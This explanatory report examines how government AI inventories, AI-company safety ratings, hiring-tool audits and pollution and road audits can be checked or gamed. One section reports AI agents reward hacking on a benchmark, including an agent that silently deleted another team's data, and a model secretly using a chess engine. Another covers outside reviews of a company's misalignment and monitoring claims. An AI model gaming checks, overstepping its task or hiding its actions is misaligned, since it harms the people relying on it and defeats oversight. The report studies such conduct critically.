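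ICE agents use Mobile Fortify, the Department of Homeland Security's face-matching app, to photograph people and check the images against government databases. FedScoop reported that in January ICE listed the app as high-impact and in use, but had not finished the impact assessment or identified the possible effects. GAO found in February that the department's inventory contained the required information, which is consistent with FedScoop's report because an inventory entry can be complete even when it records unfinished work.

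EconoTimes dates the department's later update to June 12 and reports that the new entry described the monitoring protocols as sufficient and established. The entry gave no results or performance rate, and ICE added that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. CBP may well be doing the monitoring. But outsiders can't tell whether ICE had the safeguards by April 3 or broke the rule by continuing to use the app without them. Dated test results and a log of wrong matches would show which. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards.

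Some uses never reach the public list. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had left 66 uses on its internal inventory out of public reporting without formal justification. The FBI's head of AI said the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* counted 50 FBI uses in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory.

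Timing may explain most of the FBI gap. The bureau's listed uses had more than doubled in the previous year, the public inventory is annual, and an approved use may not have started. Approval dates would show how many of the 89 extra uses existed when the Justice Department compiled its list. If most of them did, the bureau would need to explain each omission, for example by showing that the use was classified.

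### Testing without documents at the IRS

Inspectors general can see records that reporters can't, and two of them published reports on agencies' AI in September 2026. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an audit by the Treasury inspector general for tax administration. Programme managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had been checking the quality of the data behind their AI systems. Of the five cases the auditors looked at, one had documents describing the testing procedures and the other four had no testing documents.

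A scorecard based on documents would have given the IRS 20%. If the staff were right, the true figure could have been as high as 100%, and the paperwork understated the practice. Agencies that game a scorecard overstate their practice, but a grader who assumes every gap between reports and practice is an exaggeration will get cases like this wrong. Managers admitted that they had not made documentation a priority and that it would probably improve their decisions about risk.

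An interview is also a kind of self-certification, and people rarely tell an auditor that they skipped the tests. Saved, dated code and output files would be better evidence, and a data scientist who ran a check should be able to run it again. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency.

The audit also found that the IRS was late with impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses. The agency promised to complete them "as of November 2026", seven months after the deadline. It had evidently kept some of these uses running without a completed assessment, although OMB's rule required it to stop them.

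The number of AI uses at the IRS is also unclear. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) puts it in the hundreds, while FedScoop found 61 in the Treasury Department's latest inventory. The IRS may have added many since, or the higher number may include projects that the inventory counts differently. But GAO had reported in March 2026 that tools for building criminal cases were missing from the IRS inventory, so omissions explain at least part of the gap.

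### A disputed label at the Small Business Administration

The SBA inspector general reported in September that the agency's AI governance board had never met, according to FedScoop, and that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The SBA therefore had little basis for listing no such uses in April.

The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it said it was expanding the work. The inspector general believed the use was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

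The managers may have meant that a flag only starts an inquiry and that a person decides whether to pursue the borrower. The case files would show whether investigators found their own evidence or mostly relied on the flag. The pilot belonged on the list regardless of who is right about the label, because OMB requires agencies to report pilots as well as finished systems.

According to FedScoop, GAO found that the SBA had deployed a machine-learning tool against loan fraud in 2021 and later discontinued it. If the tool was still running when the SBA reported no AI uses for the first inventories, then the agency's clean result in GAO's 2023 audit came from an omission. The SBA did not post its first inventory until March 2026.

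The inspector general made six recommendations, and the SBA agreed with all of them. The report lists all six as "resolved", which here means the two sides agree on what the SBA should do. The inspector general will close them only after seeing evidence that the SBA has carried them out. A scorecard that counted resolved recommendations would have given the SBA 100% on the day the report came out.

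## Ratings of AI companies and their safety practices

The people who rate AI companies grade what a company publishes and what it gives them on request, so a score depends partly on how willing the company is to share information. They can't demand test logs or question the staff who signed them, as an inspector general can at a government agency.

Three ratings have had several editions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades nine companies on their safety practices. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which dangers they will look for in their models and how they will respond if they find them. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes SaferAI's method. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford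 researchers run with colleagues at other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published its latest edition.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Seven outside experts whom the institute chose | SaferAI's staff | University researchers |
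| What they grade | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria | 100 yes-or-no indicators |
| Data | Published documents, news reports, other people's safety tests and a company survey | Published safety frameworks | Reports by the companies, or by the researchers if a company sends none |
| Scale | A+ to F | 0% to 100% | 0 to 100 |
| Edition | July 2026 | July 2025 (SaferAI has updated its ratings since) | December 2025 |
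| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 35% | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | xAI, 18% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

A company's rating depends heavily on the grading scale. SaferAI called Anthropic's score of 35% "weak", and on a school scale it would be an F. A year later, the institute's panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, using indicators borrowed from SaferAI. Anthropic had revised the framework in between, but the revision is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the panel also criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments.

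### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters they rarely publish, such as their rules on whistleblowing and outside testing before a release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

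The experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They had no formula for combining the indicators, so each expert decided what mattered most. The institute averaged their grades into domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall grade. It publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so nobody outside the institute can recalculate the results the way anyone could recalculate a FITARA risk grade from the IT Dashboard.

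The six domains count equally, so a company gets as much credit for sharing information as for planning how to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for planning for control. A company can raise its overall grade by publishing more documents without improving its plans for control.

Two of the indicators also concern the company's dealings with the institute. One records whether the company answered the survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. A company could fairly object that declining to sign a campaign statement isn't a safety failure. The reviewers could ignore both indicators, but readers can't tell whether they did.

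### Four editions of the index

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

OpenAI's latest drop, from just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ to just below it, probably means nothing. The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, though one passage of its text still gives a C+. The overall score is an average of six domains, so a drop of 0.03 equals a drop of about 0.2 in one domain. The panel gained a new member for this edition. If five people graded a domain and the new member graded it one full letter lower than a predecessor had, that alone would produce the change.

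The institute also added two indicators in 2026, on serious safety incidents and on military use. Some of the conduct they cover dates from 2024, so a company could lose marks in 2026 for something it had been doing all along. The reviewers also applied the military indicator unevenly. All the leading American companies had dropped earlier bans on military work or were seeking defence contracts, but the institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic.

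The new indicators can't explain much of xAI's fall. Both belong to one domain, Current Harms, which would have had to drop more than three full letter grades to lower the overall score by 0.52. More likely causes are xAI's bad conduct and its failure to answer the survey, which it had completed for the previous two editions. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of minors, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But without survey answers, reviewers may not be able to tell whether a company has a small safety team or just hasn't described it.

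Meta's rating rose for a similar mix of reasons. It ran more tests of its models for dangerous abilities, which is new conduct. It published a fuller safety framework, which may describe new conduct or record what staff were already doing. It also answered the survey this time, which let reviewers see unpublished parts of its whistleblowing policy. They thought the policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from criticising the company. Press reports allowed the panel to consider Meta's conduct here as well as its written policy.

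Anthropic's score has barely moved since July 2025, although in early 2026 the company replaced a promise to pause development unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework because the panel considered it the most detailed. The panel seems to have given more weight to how detailed a framework was than to how binding it was, but this is hard to confirm because the grades are confidential.

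The institute could separate these causes by asking the current panel to regrade the December 2025 evidence. Any difference from the old grades would come from changes in the reviewers and indicators, and the rest of the change in grades since then would come from the companies.

### Transparency scores and safety frameworks over time

In 2023 the Stanford team searched for public information and scored ten companies out of 100. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2024 the team asked companies to send in reports. All eight companies that were in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points, and much of the improvement came from information they had never published before. The companies had disclosed more but had not necessarily changed how they built their models. Because the index measures disclosure,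 this still counts as improvement if the new information is true and useful. A company would be gaming the index if it disclosed something vague that technically earned the point.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Those four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, and some of 2024's high scorers were no longer in the index. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell less, from 55 to 49.

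| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |

Part of Meta's drop came from its decision to release its Llama 4 models without a technical report. IBM's rise shows that a company could still score high under the stricter indicators. Rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 indicators would show how much of OpenAI's drop came from the stricter indicators.

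In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the seven companies that reported on themselves averaged about 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged about 25. Filling in the form may not have raised anyone's score, since companies that are more willing to disclose information are presumably more likely to complete a long form. Most of the difference comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four that reported on themselves (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 37, less than the 46 for Anthropic, whose report the researchers compiled without its help.

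Anthropic's score from SaferAI fell from 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, in October 2024 to 35% in July 2025. SaferAI had made its criteria more detailed, and Anthropic had narrowed its promises about protecting its models from insiders days before it released a new generation of them. Over the same period, xAI's score rose from 0% to 18%, mainly because it had published a draft framework where it previously had none. A year later, the institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

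### What the companies and the raters say to each other

After SaferAI and the institute published ratings in July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson raised the most common objection, that the reports did not cover all of the company's safety work. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, replied in effect that his rating measured firm commitments, and that Google had made few of them despite doing good safety research.

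The objection is stronger against the AI Safety Index, which aims to grade practice. The institute concedes most of the objection, saying that it can't verify what companies tell it, must assume their official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. It gives the example of cybersecurity, where it doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting their models from theft because it has no good evidence of how much each one spends. It uses a survey to let companies fill such gaps.

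The Stanford team gives companies more opportunity to contest their scores. It showed draft scores to the ten companies in its first edition, and eight disputed some points. The corrections raised the average by only about one point out of 100, so either the researchers had mostly read the documents correctly or the companies had little to add. Wan and colleagues disclose that Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after they had finalised the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

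In 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, argued that the single score in Stanford's transparency index gave a distorted picture of transparency and rewarded companies for paperwork about their products. BLOOMZ, a model from a volunteer research project that had published its training data, scored 53, while Meta's Llama 2, whose training data were secret, scored 54. The index covered how companies distribute a model and handle its users as well as how they build it, and a volunteer project has few policies on users to disclose. Which model is more transparent depends on what a reader wants to know, though an outside scientist would usually choose BLOOMZ.

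### Measuring how often agents cheat

Some raters test companies' models directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the checks on its work without doing the work properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

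| Company | Grade in the AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Cheating rates, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The two kinds of evidence are consistent for xAI but not for Google DeepMind, which ranks third in the index yet made both a model that rarely cheats and the worst model Gray Swan tested. A company grade doesn't show this difference between models, so someone choosing an agent to run a payroll needs information about the specific model.

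Small differences at the top don't mean much. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is too high for one scenario to explain, since it is equivalent to cheating every time in nearly 16 of the 25.

What counts as cheating can also depend on the wording of a task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an earlier Astra model that he was evaluating its ability to play chess, and it used a chess engine in all 20 games. After he added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. The first instruction was arguably ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count them among its abilities, but that doesn't excuse the model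 for never mentioning the engine in its final answers.

The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from the usual argument for testing models on such tasks. The argument is plausible, but a cheating rate on shared files doesn't test it. For that, a company would have to compare the rates with what the same models do in serious work.

Companies don't supply Gray Swan's results, which is a big advantage over a survey, but they may still have some influence. Gray Swan sells security services to AI developers, and its December 2 changelog entry mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, so at least one developer seems to have contributed to that benchmark. Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence, but outsiders can't inspect its private test items.

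### Examining a company's safety argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviews the arguments that companies make about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It claimed that they probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that severe hidden misbehaviour across most situations was very unlikely. It added that if some of this was wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

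Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked whether the evidence supported the section's claims. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave Anthropic's training and safeguards little of the credit, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

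A rater who reads only the conclusions of Anthropic's report and METR's review would record that both found the risk low. But if the risk is low because of the models' limits, it will rise as the models improve, and the next report may need much better evidence to reach the same conclusion. The reviewers also saw examples of Anthropic's monitoring that the company withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rater using only the public version would have graded the monitoring too generously.

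The AI Safety Index counts outside review of risk reports among the strengths of Anthropic's safety framework. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report and concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. An indicator based only on whether an outsider reviewed the report gives the same credit whatever the outsider concluded. The Index's reviewers may have taken METR's findings into account, but a score calculated from that indicator alone would not reflect them.

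METR also depends on the company it reviews. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access the following month for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence was withheld.

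A second November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes that threshold, and the August report includes a section on updating it. The update may well have made the threshold clearer, but a company that can redefine its own warning threshold is in much the same position as an agency that decides which of its AI uses are high-impact.

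### Why testers keep their questions secret

Developers train models on vast amounts of text, including web pages where people have posted test questions with the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model can work out 600 of them and has memorized the answers to another 300. It scores 90%, but it would score only about 60% on new questions of the same kind. This can happen by accident. A developer could also train on the questions deliberately to raise the score, and Goodhart's law suggests that some will.

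The questions in several of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index's Current Harms domain are public, so scores on them may be too high. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, started a platform meant to avoid this problem. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations with data that others can't access supply a data set and a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the data, scores them all in the same way and posts the results with the name of the organisation that submitted each model.

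Keeping test data hidden doesn't fully prevent gaming. A developer could submit 50 versions of a model, learn from the scores which changes help, and advertise the best one. NIST posts every submission, which makes this easier to notice. Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away, and the published average may be too high. The first three tasks are also unrelated to companies' safety practices. Models had to read 641 images from quantum devices and 10,000 pictures of genetic data, and recognise emergencies in 3,000 public safety images.

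Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Hoang could question the chess test because he could read its instructions, but nobody outside Gray Swan can read the instructions for its 25 scenarios. A tester could reduce the problem by publishing a few retired questions each year or letting an auditor read all the questions. Whether or not the questions are secret, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make its score less informative.

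### What a low score costs

The AI companies in these ratings face no equivalent of a House hearing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told IEEE Spectrum that the aim of its first index was "not to shame anybody". He hoped executives would react as universities do to their rankings, by grumbling and then trying to do better. The index seems to have had a little of that effect on Meta. When Reuters asked xAI about its grade in December 2025, the company replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated message.

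Wan and colleagues noticed that all five companies in their index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no reason to aim for a high one. This is the threshold effect again, with an informal cut-off. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers ask for documents before signing, so their scores may owe more to those customers than to the index. Stanford HAI likewise concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

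Legislation could put more pressure on AI companies. In its report, the institute cites an Illinois law that requires independent audits and the European Union's AI Act, but warns that both will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously. New York City has already tried a similar approach on a smaller scale.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must get an independent auditor to check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

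For each sex and racial group, the audit calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. American lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters say they give the score and the résumé equal weight can conclude that it has nothing to post, much as a federal agency can decide that a tool is not a principal basis for a decision.

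In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no summary might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. They used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell from a missing document whether an employer has complied.

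Nearly all the audits that employers posted had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that the law's definition doesn't cover it, since a published 0.6 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer and the fine for not posting an audit is small. A scorecard that averaged the posted ratios would therefore have measured only the employers willing to publish their results.

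In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them, and the complaints they do make may not reach the department. When auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

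The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department's count gives a compliance rate of 97%, compared with 47% if each of the auditors' 17 cases involved a different company. The auditors called their cases potential because they too relied mostly on what they could see from outside the companies. To settle these cases, the city would have to ask each employer how its recruiters use the scores. It could find employers that have posted nothing by asking vendors of screening software for their customer lists.

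## Experiments on auditors and random checks

Employers in New York City find and pay the auditors who check their hiring tools. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose their pollution auditors the same way, and economists ran an experiment there to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to send the state's pollution control board an audit every year. The auditor had to visit three times and take air and water samples. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running and could lose their certification over a false report. But a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800, while factories paid about $480 on average and could buy a report for $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors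 can't have taken all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the board changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
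- Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the team could compare reports with measurements under both systems.

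| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particulates just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

At plants with their own auditors, 59% of the rechecks were over the limit for particulates, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. If the plants had really cut their emissions to just under the limit, the rechecks would have bunched there too. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new rules, which shows that they knew how to measure.

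About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depended partly on a few very dirty plants. The estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the team capped the most extreme 1% of readings, though those readings were probably real because the plants had records of violations.

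The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo's team argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still get more work, and without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee without reporting accurately. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own.

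The new rules did not bring noticeably more plants into the audit system. About three in ten plants in each group sent in no audit, usually claiming that the requirement did not cover them. The team found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old rules. A federal agency makes a similar claim when it decides its AI use is not high-impact.

The same economists also tested whether more frequent inspections would work. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report, gives preliminary results from an experiment that randomly assigned about half of 961 plants to extra visits by inspection teams. Inspections per plant rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and citations for violations more than doubled, but serious penalties hardly increased. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, a drop that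 could have been due to chance. The board may already have known about the worst polluters, and a citation was still several steps away from a penalty.

### What Gujarat did next

The factories had gone to court to end the audits, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. According to a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, the High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

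In 2015 the board required random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the board also adopted a preset fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the auditors' work is double-checked, but it gives no pollution figures for the statewide system. This gap matters because Duflo's team had warned that the effect could fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

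In other parts of India, industries still hire their own auditors. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) cites research on the country's most polluted region, where industries often did this to get permits because the state boards lacked the staff to check. Several boards earn most of their revenue from permits, which may also make them reluctant to check closely.

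### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether a greater chance of a visit from existing government auditors would reduce theft. It covered 608 villages on Java in 2003 and 2004, each about to build a road with a grant that averaged about $8,800. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

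Olken measured missing money as the difference between what a village reported spending and what its road should have cost. To work out that cost, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, to see how much material normally disappears during building.

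In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and only the smallest could easily be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, so officials were apparently responding to the threat of an audit.

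Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because the faults auditors found rarely proved theft. They found at least one fault in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily ledger correctly, and 38% had not followed the rules for buying materials. In audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, only about 6% of the money was missing, perhaps because voters could punish misconduct that prosecutors couldn't.

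Among audited villages, however, a score one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist was associated with 5.5 percentage points less missing money. Paperwork graded by an outsider can therefore be some guide to actual practice.

Officials also seem to have benefited by giving road jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work. Olken considered whether officials hired relatives because they would work harder, but thought favouritism was more likely.

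He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it attached anonymous comment forms to the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40% with invitations alone, but the overall share of missing money fell by only 1.5 to 3 points, which could have been chance. Invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to care about, but not missing materials. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did it, the comments were more favourable and as much money went missing as before.

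Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft. Olken thought a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he did not test this. He also suggested rotating auditors, because a village that sees the same auditor every year has more opportunity to arrange a bribe.

### When an honest label pays

Both trials fit a simple rule. Suppose an agency uses AI in a way that meets OMB's definition of high-impact. If the agency labels the use honestly, it has to carry out the minimum practices, which cost C. If it labels the use "not high-impact", it pays nothing unless somebody checks the use, disagrees with the label and imposes a penalty. Call the chance of a check q, the chance that the checker disagrees d, and the penalty F. The false label then costs the agency q × d × F on average. An agency that cares only about its own costs will be honest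 when

q × d × F ≥ C

Suppose the minimum practices would take 3 staff-months, and getting caught without them would be as bad for the agency as losing 20, counting the embarrassment, the suspended tool and the work it would then have to do anyway. In a clear case, every competent checker would reject the false label, so d is 1 and the chance of a check must be at least 3/20, or 15%, to deter the agency. In a borderline case, where only half of checkers would reject the label, the chance must be at least 3/(0.5 × 20), or 30%.

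| Penalty, in staff-months | Chance of a check needed in a clear case | Chance needed when half of checkers would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 5 | 60% | No chance is high enough |
| 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 15% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 15% |

A penalty of 2 might be a critical paragraph in a report that few people read. A cynical agency would accept that criticism and skip the work, even if an auditor checked every label. Roughly the same thing happened in the Indonesian villages, where an audit was certain but proof and punishment were not.

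The rule assumes a separate penalty for every false label. Suppose an agency mislabels ten clear cases and each has a 15% chance of a check. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the resulting scandal takes 20 staff-months to handle, however many labels are false, the agency expects to lose 16 staff-months but saves 30 by mislabeling. Penalties therefore need to grow with the number of false labels.

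Checking rarely and punishing severely may save money, but it can lead agencies to mislabel their systems because checkers make mistakes. If checkers wrongly rejected 10% of correct "not high-impact" labels, then with a 30% chance of a check and a penalty of 200 staff-months, an agency would lose 6 staff-months on average by labelling a system correctly. It would lose less by calling its spelling checker high-impact and spending 3 staff-months on unnecessary safeguards. Duflo and colleagues point out that rarer rechecks also make it easier to bribe the person who does them. They favour a moderate chance of a check and a moderate penalty.

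### Why AI is harder to check than pollution

In Gujarat, the colleges remeasured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, and they could compare the readings with a legal limit. But two experienced reviewers can read the same AI impact assessment and disagree about whether it covers the most serious risks. The closest parallel in the Gujarat research is India's environmental impact assessments for large projects. Developers hire the consultants who write these, and Duflo and colleagues describe the reports as "invariably clean". They suggest that the government assign the consultants instead, but their experiment did not test this.

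A checker could concentrate on the parts of an assessment that they can measure again. If an agency reports that its benefits tool wrongly rejected 4% of old claims, the checker can rerun the tool on those claims to test the figure. To find out how much reviewers disagree about the rest, a committee could give the same 30 files to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers. If they disagreed on ten, it would be sensible to penalise agencies only for clear cases.

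Penalties differ even more between Gujarat's plants and federal agencies. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's board had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants. Federal agencies rarely face fines, and a fine would only move public money around. Shutting down a system that pays benefits could hurt the people who depend on it. A more practical penalty might be to make an agency get OMB's approval for each label for a year, instead of letting it decide its own. The delay would be a real burden, but OMB would have to be willing to impose it on its own administration.

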